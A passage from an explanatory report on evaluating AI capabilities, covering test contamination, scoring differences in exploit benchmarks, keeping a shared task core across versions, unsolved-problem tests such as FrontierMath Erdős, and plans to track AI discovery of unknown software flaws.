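These drops may be due to contamination, harder flaws in the newer version, or differences in scoring. The original gives partial credit, since Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever reaching the final stage, while OpenAI describes the newer results by how often models ran arbitrary code. A model trained before 2024, when none of the flaws in either set were public, would help separate these explanations, but it would probably be too weak to exploit any of the flaws. It would be more practical to compare a model's results on flaws made public shortly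 before its training data ended with its results on flaws made public shortly afterwards.

Replacing every task at once makes it hard to track progress. If the best score falls from 80% to 50%, the new tasks are probably harder, but nobody can tell by how much. AISI's 70-task subset avoids this by keeping a common core while the full suite grows. Evaluators can also run older models on the new tasks, which would cost $1,500 per model for five trials on each of 30 tasks at $10 a trial. Open-weight models are particularly suitable because no developer can change or withdraw them.

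Some tests don't need to be kept secret because they use problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 open mathematical problems, with a budget of $300 per problem for each model. A computer checks the proofs, so there is no answer key that could leak. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. These scores leave models plenty of room to improve but give almost no information about how those four compare.

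The closest equivalent in hacking is searching for unknown flaws in real software, and AISI said in April that it would track how well AI does this. A working attack would prove that the flaw exists. Evaluators would then have to tell the software's maintainers, and once a fix was public, later models could learn the answer from it.
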